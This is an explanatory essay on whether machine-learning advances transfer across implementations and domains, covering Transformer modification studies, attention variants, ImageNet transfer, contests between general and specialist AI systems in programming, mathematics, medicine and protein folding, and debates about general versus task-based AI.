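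Transparent attention, developed for machine translation, gives later parts of the network direct access to the outputs of earlier layers. In translation it scored 26.80 BLEU, slightly above the baseline's 26.62. But it scored 54 on SuperGLUE against the baseline's 72, and its summaries were also much worse, which testing only in translation would not have revealed.

The task scores are less reliable than the prediction errors, because the five repeated runs did not cover them. A variant called GeLU ended pre-training with the same error as the baseline but scored four points higher on SuperGLUE. This may be a real benefit or luck in a single run.

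Errors in the reimplementations could also have explained the failures, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.

### The same question at a larger size

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and bigger models (the "B" stands for billion parameters). They tested 19 modifications, though they describe 20 because their list includes the unmodified baseline. Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, with the same settings. The team averaged each model's accuracy over twelve tests of common sense, science, reading and general knowledge.

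Two copies of the same design score differently because training starts from random parameters. A gain smaller than this variation, called the noise floor, is weak evidence of improvement. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They treated a variant's gain or loss as a possible effect if it exceeded two standard deviations. By this measure, six changes helped, six did harm, and seven made no detectable difference.

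Testing many changes produces false successes. If none of the 19 had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.26% here. Only two improvements met the stricter threshold: Softpick, which replaces the function that turns attention scores into weights, and HybridNorm, which changes where each layer normalises its numbers. Five of the harmful changes also met it.

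The team then trained 12 of the changes and a baseline at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed in all three runs, each with a different random start, when the calculation broke down within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. They attribute this to a known weakness of normalising after a layer's small network instead of before it, which lets the numbers grow with depth. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one. Softpick trained without trouble and kept its gain.

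| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters (points) | Gain at 3 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm (rescales queries and keys) | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU, a gated activation | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| AttnRes (lets each layer draw on all earlier ones) | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

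The correction treats the noise as known exactly, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. A t-test, which allows for this, gives HybridNorm's single run a probability of about 11% of arising by chance, even before any correction for the number of tests. Softpick had three runs, and the team's t-test puts its probability at 0.5%. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests raises that to 10%, so neither of the two surviving improvements is secure. The three largest losses would pass this stricter test easily.

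A change that fails a strict test may still help a little. All seven of the promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them, QK-Norm with GeGLU, had been indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size. The seven comparisons aren't independent because they share a single run of the larger baseline, and an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. Still, gains of this size would be surprising if the noise at 3 billion parameters is close to 0.21 points. "Most changes do not transfer" is a fair summary of how few changes could be shown to help, but it is too strong as a claim about how many do help.

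### Softpick and sigmoid attention

Standard attention uses the softmax function, which turns relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Even when nothing in a sentence is relevant to a part of the network, that part must still put its weight somewhere. It often puts most of it on the first token, whatever that token is. This pattern, called an attention sink, occurs alongside extremely large values inside the network, which make it harder to store the model in fewer bits.

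Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, designed a replacement that can give a weight of zero. For a position with score s, the weight is

max(0, eˢ − 1) / Σ |eˢ − 1|,

where the sum runs over all positions. Any score below zero gets no weight at all, and if every score is negative, that part of the network switches off. Negative scores still count in the sum, so training can go on adjusting them. The attention sinks disappeared in the models they trained.

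Sigmoid attention goes further and removes the competition between positions. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns any single score into a number between 0 and 1. Each position then gets its weight without regard to the others, and the computer can skip the step of adding them all up. If there are a thousand positions and each starts with a weight of one half, however, the total is far too large. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, solved this at Apple by subtracting the logarithm of the number of positions, n, from each score. The weight becomes

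eˢ / (eˢ + n),

which is about 1/n for a score of zero but can still approach 1 for a high score.

Zhao and colleagues used different formulas for both techniques. For Softpick, they subtracted 1/n from each ordinary softmax weight and set negative results to zero. For sigmoid attention, they added a learned number, initially zero, to the score, took the sigmoid and divided the result by n. The table applies each formula to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and −1, keeping the learned number at zero.

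| Formula | Weight for score 2 | Weight for score 1 | Weight for score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Softpick, as Zuhri and colleagues define it | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Softpick, as Zhao and colleagues tested it | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, as Ramapuram and colleagues define it | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Sigmoid, as Zhao and colleagues tested it | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The difference matters most for sigmoid attention. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, no weight can exceed 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. Their texts were 1,024 tokens long, so even a perfect match gets a weight below 0.001, and the network would have to learn to amplify the result about a thousandfold elsewhere to compensate. With Apple's formula, a score of 10 gets a weight of 0.96 at the same length.

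This fits the pattern of failure. The worst damage was on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost nothing. In that test the model must supply the last word of a passage, often by finding one particular earlier word. Zhao and colleagues say the model failed because it lost this ability to concentrate on one position. That can't be the whole explanation, because the task-by-task losses they describe would lower the average by at most 11 points, and it fell by 16. They also found that the model's error in predicting ordinary text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, so a team that checked only this would have thought the change nearly harmless.

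Ramapuram and colleagues had much better results with sigmoid attention. Their 7-billion-parameter models averaged 59.6% across a set of language tests with sigmoid attention and 59.0% with softmax, and the two were almost level on LAMBADA. Sigmoid attention also matched softmax in image and speech recognition, and ran somewhat faster. The team had warned that dividing by n works less well without a suitable starting value and an extra scaling step. On longer texts, their own version fell behind softmax until they added another normalisation layer. The failure at Tencent is therefore good evidence that sigmoid attention is easy to get wrong, but it does little to show that the method doesn't work.

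The opposite caution applies to Softpick's success. Zuhri and colleagues, who invented it, found that it matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where its accuracy on LAMBADA was 43.5% against softmax's 49.4%. They suspect that too many parts of the network switch off and stay off, since about 21% were inactive at the end of training in the larger model and 9% in the smaller one. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that Softpick works at about the larger size. The two teams used different formulas based on the same principle, the freedom to give some positions no weight. They tested one technique, with mixed results, if the principle alone defines it, but two if the formula is part of the definition.

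### Whether a shared recipe is fair

Both teams trained every variant with settings that suit the baseline. People have spent years finding good settings for the standard Transformer, and a new design may need a different learning rate or a gentler start to training. LayerScale, one of the changes that made results worse in Tencent's tests, initially multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the rest of the training to match, as LayerScale's inventors had.

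Narang and colleagues tested this objection on one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat the original settings, and the best reduced the error from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They argue that a useful improvement should not depend much on the settings, and that if tuning were the main problem, more of the 40 changes would have suited their settings by chance. The second argument is reasonable, but a single case study can't show how the other designs would have responded to tuning.

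The disagreement is partly about what the experiment measures. An untuned comparison estimates what an engineer would gain by adding a change to a working system and leaving everything else alone. But a technique can generalise even if adapting it takes some work, so failing the untuned test rules out only an easy gain. Giving the baseline and each variant the same amount of extra tuning would be fairer, though with dozens of variants it would take a great deal of compute.

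The choice of changes also limits the conclusions. Zhao and colleagues say their set is neither complete nor random. Each change needed at least one published test on a model with half a billion parameters or more, and they chose changes to cover different parts of the network. They also simplified some changes. Their version of HyperConnections, which carries information between layers along several parallel paths, leaves out the mixing at the entrance to each layer because their shared code had no place for it. The proportion that failed therefore applies to these lists under these conditions and isn't an estimate of the failure rate of AI techniques in general.

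Both teams also tested only language tasks. Their experiments can show that a change fails to carry over between implementations, such as from Google's code to Tencent's, or between neighbouring tasks, such as from translation to summarisation, but not whether it would help with photographs or proteins.

### The winners are already in the baseline

Some improvements to the Transformer do spread. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used includes two that did well in the 2021 Google experiments. One is SwiGLU, a gated activation, and the other is RMS normalisation, a simpler and faster way of keeping the numbers in a network at a steady size. Model families such as Llama and Mistral use both. Narang and colleagues had likewise built an earlier success into their own baseline, normalising before each part of a layer, because every current implementation already did so.

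GeGLU, a gated activation that differs from SwiGLU only in the function f, shows the effect directly because both teams tested it. It clearly beat a baseline with no gates in 2021, but in 2026 it gained 0.05 points, well within the noise, over a baseline that already had SwiGLU. GeGLU still worked, but the 2026 baseline already had most of what it offers.

Once almost everyone has adopted a change, it becomes part of the baseline in later experiments and is no longer tested as a change. Most new proposals can therefore fail in every round of testing, even though the few that succeed end up in almost every language model. The list of one year's gains in the Arimaa program SHARP had the same limitation.

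### From ImageNet to leaves and satellites

Tests in a different domain are rarer. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to designs from 2022. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 57% to 83%. The team took versions already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six image collections that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. Unlike the Transformer teams, they tuned the settings extensively for each network.

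They fitted a line to the networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet to show how much additional gains on ImageNet carried over to other datasets. The table gives results in each dataset's own metric, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Images | Task | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope images of cells | Identify proteins | 2.9 |
| Automatic wildlife cameras | Identify the animal | 1.1 |
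| Skin lesions | Detect melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaves | Diagnose disease | 0.2 |
| Retinas | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Satellite pictures | Classify land use | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, later progress on ImageNet brought almost no improvement. The satellite picture task was probably too easy to leave room for any, since most networks scored above 99%. The retina task did leave room. Switching to a newer network had done very little, but the team raised the score by at least 3 points on the table's scale by using larger pictures, more training images, and more data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. With these changes, a 50-layer network scored 89.6 and a 152-layer network of the same family scored 89.0.

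Data augmentation is a general technique, so improving results on eye images doesn't always require knowledge of eye disease. But only some general techniques carried over to the practical tasks, and success on ImageNet didn't reliably predict which ones would. Even among augmentation methods, RandAugment helped on both ImageNet and the practical tasks when the team used it in pre-training, while AugMix helped only on ImageNet.

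These results come close to showing a line of work growing more specialised. The early networks brought large gains on almost every task, while the later ones kept improving on their original benchmark with little benefit on other tasks. But the definition also requires the improvements to make a technique harder to apply to other tasks, and Fang and colleagues found no sign of that. The later networks were generally about as good on the practical tasks as the ones they replaced, and engineers could adapt them in the same way.

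Progress on ImageNet does carry over to images that resemble it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 2019 comparison in which 16 networks ranked almost exactly the same on other common picture sets as on ImageNet, and two newer alternatives to ImageNet that also keep the ranking stable. Fang and colleagues point out that the picture sets in the 2019 comparison all came from the web, as ImageNet did. When they repeated one of those tests with their own methods, they too found a strong relation, so their methods do not explain the difference. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) also found a weaker relation for pictures less like ImageNet's. Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on close variants of it, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renderings and deliberately difficult pictures.

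*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) extended the comparison to newer models, testing 46 trained networks on nine ecology tasks, such as naming plankton under a microscope and recognising animal behaviour from a drone. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.55, and it fell to 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet. Some of that fall is expected, because leaving out the weaker models narrows the spread, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is unchanged. The slopes that Fang and colleagues measured do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that later ImageNet gains carried over less.

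Stevens also kept the networks' parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so his results describe trained models more than techniques. The models differ in size and training images as well as design. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks. DINOv2, a general image model, had the same ecology average but scored 86.7% on ImageNet. Another general model, SigLIP 2, had the highest ecology average, 43.5, and the best ImageNet score of any model family in the comparison.

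## General models against specialist systems

In the ecology tests, the general image model SigLIP 2 scored slightly higher than the specialist BioCLIP 2. If such results became typical, companies would have little reason to build a separate system for each domain. Eric Drexler, Rohin Shah and Robin Hanson disagreed about this before large language models were widely used. Since then, general models and specialist systems have competed directly in several fields.

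### Three forecasts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation or planning, each with a bounded task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could do almost anything even if no single program could. Drexler gave his engineering reason in a section heading: "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies."

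Shah doubted this, in a review that Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. An end-to-end system learns a whole job from examples, without human-designed stages between the input and the output. Shah thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end systems beat structured ones wherever they are possible. They had already done so in vision and language, and robotics seemed to be following. He still expected services to arrive first, because structured systems tend to need less computing, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic Hanson quotes added that if many services need similar abilities, it is probably more efficient to merge them.

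Hanson compared the question to an old one about whether a few giant firms would take over every industry, as Marx and Engels expected. According to Hanson, most scholars now think that a firm gains by making something itself mainly when the work needs close coordination with its other decisions, or when a contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and he saw no reason to assume that AI services would differ. He also thought people were too impressed by how little visible structure learned systems have. Even the best ones had a lot of structure, he wrote, and systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

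A company can sell one language model for translation, summarising and coding, and its engineers can still give the model plenty of internal structure. To learn anything from a contest between a general model and a specialist, we have to ask whether it was the winner's architecture, its training procedure or the trained model itself that was general. We also need to know whether the general model had learned from data in the contested domain, and how much computing each system used.

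### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. The problems have subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI entered a specialist system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the system. The team started from o1, a general language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through many intermediate steps before answering. They trained it further on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

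The procedure treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model also wrote code to generate test inputs and code to validate them. The team ran every program on 256 of these inputs and grouped those whose outputs always agreed. They ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, with weights tuned on earlier years' contests. They then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

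A few months later the team ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems. They sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, without dividing the problems or grouping the programs. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a contest website where the best human programmers compete.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
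|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360 points. The selection procedure had added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, and replacing the whole system with o3 added another 183. During training, o3 also learned a checking method that resembles part of the hand-designed procedure. For some problems, it writes a second, slow but simple program and compares the two programs' answers on small inputs.

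Shah would have expected this result, but the comparison was far from equal. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. The team removed the human strategy for the contest, but o3 had still learned to write and test code in training. They also didn't apply the old selection procedure to o3's programs, so we can't tell whether it would have raised the score of 396.

The procedure was hard to apply to other kinds of task because it relied partly on the sample tests that contests publish. OpenAI could not use such tactics when it tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of larger software projects without public tests. The general model o1 still completed about 64% of the projects at the first attempt.

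Two years later, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) reported in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a specialist system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. They ran the system during the contest, under the same limits on time and submissions, but the organisers did not supervise the run. The system used up to 760 graphics processors, far more computing power than a contestant has.

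The team collected 22,000 past contest problems and had a general model write worked solutions to them. They trained Nemotron-3-Ultra, a language model from Nvidia, to imitate these solutions, and called the result Ultra-CC. They then ran it in a search procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, GenCorrect generates 200 programs for a problem, groups similar ones, submits ten, and gives the model the scores and some earlier programs to improve on. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points with single attempts and 502 after five rounds. Grouping and selecting programs, which o3 had seemed to make unnecessary, was useful again with a stronger model and feedback.

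The case for specialising the model itself is weaker. With one attempt at each of the 2025 problems, the extra training that produced Ultra-CC raised Nemotron-3-Ultra's score from 45.5% to 59.4% of the points. GLM-5.2, the general model that wrote the training solutions, earned 66.0%. GLM-5.2 may have had an unfair advantage, because Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 problems from their own training data but could not remove them from GLM-5.2's. But they report GenCorrect scores only for their own models, and GLM-5.2 might have scored even higher with the same five rounds.

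There is little evidence that the team's last changes for the contest improved its score. These included a final round with 1,000 candidates and a compressed model that was 3.7 times as fast but less accurate. Afterwards the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the 2026 problems. It averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so it could easily have produced the live score.

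Specialisation has a clearer advantage in how much computing a model needs. Ficek and colleagues also trained a small model, Nano-CC, which uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Training raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 21.7% to 48.5%. The untuned Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 45.5% while using 55 billion parameters per token, about 18 times as many. On two other collections of contest problems, Nano-CC was slightly behind, at 51.0% against 54.0% and 71.6% against 72.6%. A specialist can therefore roughly match a much larger general model from the same family with far less computing per token. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond programming contests, and Nano-CC itself began as a general model.

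### Mathematical olympiads

Specialist systems came close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and general models passed the gold-medal threshold a year later. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems. They earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind combined a language model with AlphaZero's training loop. The program searches for a proof, Lean checks whether it has found one, and the network learns from the successful searches. Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. The team used another language model to translate about a million problems into Lean so that the program had enough practice. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, trained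 on artificial geometry problems, with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules.

AlphaProof was a specialist system, but its success is also evidence that AlphaZero's method generalised. Adapting the method took a lot of effort. People had to translate the olympiad problems into formal language by hand, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

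In July 2025, Deep Think, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental reasoning model, with former medallists as graders.

DeepMind said that it had trained this version of Gemini on theorem-proving and other problems with many steps, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. The model was general in that it could also do unrelated work, but it had plenty of domain data. Neither company said how much computing its model had used. The scores of 28 and 35 also come from different problems, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure how much better the general models were.

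Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, so nobody needs to trust the model that found them. The scores don't reflect this advantage. Mathematicians had to read Deep Think's proofs to check them. Experts can easily do this for five olympiad solutions, but it would be hard for thousands of long proofs, so a general model may still need a specialised checker for that kind of work.

### Medical language models

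Medicine seems a good domain for specialist language models, because it has a large technical literature and mistakes can harm patients. In 2023, Google trained its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft responded with *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They reached 90.2% with GPT-4, a general model, without changing its parameters. For every question, their program found similar ones in the MedQA training set and put them in the prompt with worked answers. It then asked GPT-4 several times with the options in a different order and took the most common answer. So although the model was general, the procedure around it used medical data and extra computing. The two systems also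 had different base models, and GPT-4 may have been better than PaLM 2 from the start.

Jeong, Garg, Lipton and Oberst (2024) removed that problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from, so the medical training was the main difference within each pair. They also chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make its general counterpart look worse than it is. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. In the other 49.8%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

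This is better evidence against specialising than GPT-4's higher scores. The medical models had all the training of their general counterparts plus more, so they had used more computing power, but they did better in only about one comparison in eight. This is probably because the general models had already learned from a lot of public medical text, and further training on similar text added little while weakening other skills.

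The result covers models from 2023 and 2024 and mostly exam-style questions. It may not apply to a hospital that trains a model on its own records, which are not in any general model's training data. Specialist training can help most when the developers have data that nobody else has.

### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3, appeared in 2024 and also handles proteins bound to other molecules. It kept the step that updates each pair of positions through every third one. In this step, called triangle multiplication, the network updates the list of numbers z(i, j) that it keeps for each pair by adding

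Σ A z(i, k) × B z(j, k),

where A and B are learned matrices, the multiplication works entry by entry, and the sum runs over every third position k.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, asked whether a model needs any of this. Their system, built at Apple, uses ordinary Transformer blocks with no pair lists and no triangle operations. It learns by a method that is common in image generation, called flow matching. In training, the program mixes the true atom positions x with random positions ε,

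x(t) = t · x + (1 − t) · ε,

and the network learns to predict the difference x − ε, which points from the noise towards the true structure. To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions and moves the atoms step by step in the predicted direction. It gets information about the amino acid sequence from a protein language model.

The table gives the average TM-score, which measures how well the overall shape matches the true one and equals 1 for a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder of the two tests.

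| System | Source of sequence information | Pair and triangle modules | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Related sequences from databases | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | Protein language model | Yes | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

AlphaFold 2 is well ahead on CASP14, but it also takes related sequences as input. ESMFold is a closer match to SimpleFold because both use a language model, and each does better on one of the two tests. Wang and colleagues point out that a test with a single correct structure favours systems that learn to give a single answer, such as ESMFold. ESMFlow, a version of ESMFold that other researchers retrained to generate a range of structures, did worse than ESMFold on both tests. SimpleFold also generates a range,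 and it did better than ESMFlow on both. SimpleFold's plain design therefore does not clearly lose to systems with similar types of input and training.

SimpleFold did especially well on proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them. The structures it sampled matched the two known shapes with an average score of 0.893, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow, a generative version of AlphaFold 2.

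However, SimpleFold's architecture was much more general than its training. About 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train the largest version came from experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions from earlier specialist systems, including AlphaFold 2. In programming, by contrast, Ultra-CC learned from a general model's solutions. SimpleFold shows that a plain network can learn much of what the specialist systems had found, but not that it could have found as much without them.

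Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*. They started from Boltz-1, an open system based on AlphaFold 3, and compared three versions of its backbone, the large central part of the network, using the same training data. Pairformer, AlphaFold 3's backbone, uses triangle multiplication and several kinds of attention. Pairmixer keeps the triangle multiplication and removes the attention. The third backbone is a plain Transformer, which uses attention along the sequence and does not update the pair lists. The team reconnected some of the surrounding parts so that the Transformer would get the information it needed. The accuracy score in the table, lDDT, measures how well a model predicts the distances between nearby atoms, on a scale from 0 to 1.

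| Backbone | Small model: accuracy | Small model: GPU-days of training | Large model: accuracy | Large model: GPU-days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0.68 | 86 | 0.70 | 232 |
| Pairformer | 0.74 | 125 | 0.78 | 421 |
| Pairmixer | 0.73 | 98 | 0.78 | 269 |

The small Pairmixer was more accurate than the large plain Transformer after less than half as much training computation, so extra computation does not explain the specialist design's advantage. The difference was larger in predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, where Pairformer and Pairmixer produced an acceptable prediction in 23% of cases and the Transformer in 8%. The Transformer did better only on RNA, scoring 0.61 against 0.58 and 0.59 for the others, but that test had just 27 structures.

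The test also separates attention's contribution from that of the other parts, which AlphaFold 2's own results could not do. In this later descendant, removing attention, the general technique, from the backbone did not reduce accuracy at the largest size, while removing the specialised triangle operations reduced it by 0.08. All three versions still used attention in the Transformer that places the atoms at the end.

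More data could still change this result, as it did when Transformers overtook convolutional networks in image recognition. SimpleFold's results give only limited support for expecting the same in proteins. Its CASP14 score rose from 0.611 to 0.712 as the model grew from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest version had nearly twice as many parameters as the 1.6-billion-parameter model and more than four times as many training structures, but it scored only 0.008 higher.

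Designers have mostly kept the specialised parts. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) reduces the computation needed for the triangle operations but keeps them. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) describes a network with six ordinary Transformer layers followed by seven blocks based on AlphaFold's design. Although habit may partly explain these choices, they and the controlled test make protein structure the best current example of a domain where specialist design gives better accuracy. It is also the case that best fits Hanson's forecast, because AlphaFold 3 handled a wider range of molecules than AlphaFold 2 but still needed much of the same structure.

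### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give both sides the same data, the same total computing and equal time from equally skilled people, and use problems that appeared after both had finished training. A test of architecture should compare systems that differ only in architecture, while a test of specialised training should start both sides from the same trained model, as the medical study did with its pairs. None of these contests meets every condition, and each lacks a comparison that would make its result easier to interpret.

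| Contest | What was general | Domain data on the general side | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o1-ioi | The trained model and the choice of programs | Yes | The old selection procedure applied to o3's programs |
| GLM-5.2 and Ultra-CC | The trained model | Very likely | GenCorrect with GLM-5.2 inside it |
| Deep Think and AlphaProof | The trained model | Yes | Both systems on the same new problems, with equal computing |
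| General and medical language models | The trained model | Very likely, in public text | The same amount of extra training on general text |
| SimpleFold and AlphaFold 2 | The architecture | Yes | Both designs with the same inputs and training structures |

Equal computing is harder to define than it sounds, because a general model spreads its training cost over many domains. Suppose a general model costs 1,000 units to train and people use it in 50 domains, so each domain's share is 20 units. Each use costs 0.01 units. A specialist costs 30 units to train and 0.001 units per use, and the two are equally accurate. After n uses in the domain, their total costs are

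20 + 0.01n for the general model and 30 + 0.001n for the specialist.

The specialist becomes cheaper after about 1,100 uses. If people used the general model in only ten domains, each domain's share would be 100 units and the specialist would be cheaper from the first use. The specialist's 30 units should also include a share of the cost of any general model it was built from. Nano-CC, for example, was built from Nemotron-3-Nano.

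With costs like these, it makes sense to build specialists for tasks that people repeat often and to use general models for the many tasks that come up rarely. A customer would see something much like Drexler's collection of services, even if a few general models provided most of them.

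## Whether a broad model has general skills or many trained ones

A general model that does well in fifty domains may have learned skills that carry over from one domain to another, or its developers may have trained it on all fifty. Researchers call it transfer when training in one domain improves results in another. Coverage is the range of domains included in training. Customers who use the model only in those fifty domains have little reason to care which explanation is right, but the answer matters a great deal for predicting how it will do in a fifty-first.

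### What an average score hides

Suppose models A and B both scored 20% in each of ten domains before training, and both average 70% afterwards. The developers then repeat the training ten times for each model, each time leaving out a different domain and then testing the model on it.

| | Before training | Trained on all ten domains | Average on the domain left out | Share of the gain that survives |
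|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 25% | 10% |

The last column is the gain without practice in the domain divided by the gain with practice, so for A it is (60 − 20) / (70 − 20). Most of A's improvement is transfer, while most of B's comes from practice in each domain. This difference isn't visible in their average scores over the ten domains, which are the same.

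Hardly anyone can run this test in full on a large language model. Pre-training data includes much of the public web, and repeating pre-training without medicine, for example, would cost about as much as the original run, even if somebody could find and remove all the medical text. Researchers instead train a finished model further in one domain and measure the change in others. This can show whether the new training carries over, but it can't show that the other domains were new to the model, and they usually weren't.

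### Ngo's two routes to capable AI

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a related distinction between task-based and generalisation-based approaches. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology, although people still have to design each use of it. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no training for them by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. His example was GPT-2, which set records on several language tests with no training beyond pre-training.

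Ngo expected the task-based route to achieve a great deal wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would be the first to produce superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought running a company would be harder, because a chief executive's decisions about strategy or hiring depend on the industry, the competitors, the firm's culture and how all of these will change. Nobody can simulate those conditions well, and there are too few chief executives to learn from directly. He therefore expected developers to train systems on other tasks with plenty of data and rely on the skills carrying over, much as evolution and childhood prepare people for jobs that were part of neither.

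Ngo treated the two routes as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks are arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero practised only against itself and then faced other opponents, which could count as one task or two. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he also rejected Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. He thought that to keep memorising more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a high level of abstraction. If he is right, training on many domains can eventually produce skills that transfer to new ones, because learning what the domains share becomes easier than learning each one separately.

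### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers and so supply the reward. Testing the trained models in other subjects is a good way to see whether the training transfers, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the clearest positive result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

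| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as conversation (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

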